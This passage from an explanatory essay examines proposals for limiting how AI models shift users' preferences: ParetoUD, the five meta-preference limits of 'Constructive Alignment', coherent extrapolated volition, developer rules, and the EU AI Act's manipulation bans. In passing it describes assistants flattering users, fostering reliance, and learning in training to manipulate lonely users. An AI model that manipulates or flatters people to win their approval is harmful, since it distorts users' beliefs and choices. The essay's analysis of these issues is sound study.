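Only two of the eight leave both men alone whatever the designer picks. Constrained real-time reward forbids any plan that takes preferences off their natural course. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only if it is *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every self the person could become rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one for which no other plan would be better for one self without being worse for another.

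They illustrate ParetoUD with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows an assistant to push Taylor into either career, even though this will change what Taylor wants, but it doesn't determine which career to choose.

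Cases like Taylor's may be rare. Diana gets no nudges under ParetoUD because her tired self objects, so a personal trainer built this way would do very little training. *Constructive Alignment* also argues that ParetoUD would probably often recommend doing nothing. The problem could grow with the system's abilities, because a more capable assistant could turn Derek into more kinds of person, and an objection from any one of them would rule out an action.

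Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for a system to pursue when its users change, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without one. A good friend might encourage Derek to try a month of poetry and then ask how it was going. Similarly, economists have proved that no voting rule can meet every reasonable demand at once, and countries still hold elections. The comparison with a friend is limited, because a friend's mistake affects one person and a friend's job rarely depends on how much time Derek spends with them. Carroll and colleagues note that companies will build real systems under economic pressures that often conflict with users' well-being.

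### Preferences about preferences

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from early 2026, gives up on leaving people unchanged and argues that designers should govern how systems influence them instead. In its model, a system tries to increase a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to five limits that the paper calls *meta-preferences*:

- **Inner coherence:** the system may create only so much conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as short-term wants and lasting values.
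- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, the person mustn't be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences may move only so far from where they would have gone under a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system mustn't make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

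Each limit catches some cases that the others miss. Alice is satisfied with her unhealthy routine, so her case passes the test of reflective endorsement. But if the assistant left her with false beliefs about her health by soothing her worries, it would violate epistemic integrity. That limit applies only to matters of fact. If Ruth knows that her friends mean no harm and still dislikes their jokes, bounded influence is the limit most likely to help her.

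Under the paper's definition of bounded influence, though, any permanent change eventually breaks the limit, however small or welcome it is. The system has a budget, and at every step it uses up an amount equal to the gap between the person's expected preferences and the baseline. A gap of one point that lasts a hundred steps therefore uses as much of the budget as a gap of ten points that lasts ten. If an assistant had suggested Daniel's first jazz concert, his love of jazz would eventually use up the budget.

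The formula for the paper's second limit caps the size of the gap at any one time, although the paper describes it as a cap on the speed of change. A system could therefore reach the full permitted gap in a single step. Both limits also compare averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to make the daughter ten points keener on teasing or ten points less keen would count as having no influence on her. Designers could fix these flaws, and the paper presents its mathematics as a starting point. It reports no experiments and leaves open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how strict each limit should be.

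It is less clear how to decide who should set the limits. The paper takes the term "meta-preferences" from Franklin and colleagues, but its five limits don't come from the user in the way that the daughter's wish not to enjoy cruel jokes comes from her. The researchers chose the limits, and they say that other choices would be possible. Users have a say mainly through reflective endorsement, which relies on their opinion at the end of the period, after the system has had its full effect on them.

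A designer could ask each user instead. The daughter might say at fifteen that the assistant may make her more patient but must leave her sense of humour alone. However, the paper's review of the psychology suggests that asking people also influences them. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the two figures are equivalent. They may be at least as easy to sway on an unfamiliar question about who they would like to become.

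Preferences about preferences can also shift. After years with a flattering assistant, Ruth may come to think that being easily hurt is a sign of depth, and no longer want to be tougher. A system that keeps following the wishes she recorded at thirty risks lock-in, but one that updates them could loosen its own limits by influencing what she wants. The choice between initial and real-time reward therefore also applies to preferences about preferences. A designer could ask people what influence they accept before they start using a system, ask again every year, and allow only the influence that every answer permits. That would protect Ruth from gradual shifts in what she wants, but like ParetoUD it would give each of her past selves a veto over the system's influence.

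In 2004, Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem with a proposal called *coherent extrapolated volition*. A powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and only where those wishes agreed. Flattering a user today shouldn't change what a wiser version of that user would want, so the system would gain nothing from it.

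Aiming for what a wiser version of the user would want works only if the starting point is safe. If Ruth has already lost her taste for teasing, a wiser version of her might want something different than if she still had it. Somebody also has to decide what counts as thinking better. Carroll and colleagues class the proposal as a form of privileged reward. Derek's case shows that fixing the target doesn't stop a system from changing the person. A wiser Derek might have foreseen that he would hate being a poet, but nobody knows how to compute what that wiser Derek would say.

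### What developers promise and what the law forbids

Companies that run chatbots have taken a more practical approach by writing rules about how a model may influence people. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions instruct models not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. They also tell models not to flatter users, and an October 2025 revision added an instruction to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

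In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude, as long as they would, on reflection, endorse doing so. It also notes that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

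These rules mostly concern methods, so they apply more clearly to Elsa's cult than to the family's podcasts. An assistant that plays a podcast after dinner isn't hiding anything or arguing for anything. Anthropic's condition about reliance could cover the podcasts, because the family might not endorse them if they considered the long-term effects of those evenings. But that is the test of approval under full information, which had no clear result in Ruth's case.

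A written rule also helps only if training produces a model that follows it. If a developer forbade manipulation in a document but rewarded the model for users' approval in training, as Williams and Carroll did in their simulation, the training would work against the rule.

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this into law. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

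Because of the words "or the effect", a company can break the law without having aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. According to the Act's preamble, the company needn't have intended the harm either. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to a technique that a model picked up in training. A chatbot that had learned by itself to manipulate lonely users might escape the ban if the word refers to the company's purpose, but would be covered if it describes the kind of technique. The second reading fits the preamble better, because "or the effect" would add little to a ban that required a plan to manipulate.

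A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It too applies to a system's effects as well as its aims, and it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The preamble mentions harms that build up over time. The ban could apply to the son's endlessly adjusting game if it exploited his age and seriously damaged his health.

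Neither ban covers most of the changes that worried Ammann or Dai. Both concern behaviour and significant harm, and a change in taste may involve neither. Ruth was never tricked into a decision, and the family's podcasts aren't deceptive. Ruth no longer enjoys being teased, but a court would be unlikely to call that significant harm. The assistant could end the family's teasing at the table without breaking Article 5, even if its manufacturer had known from the start that this would happen.
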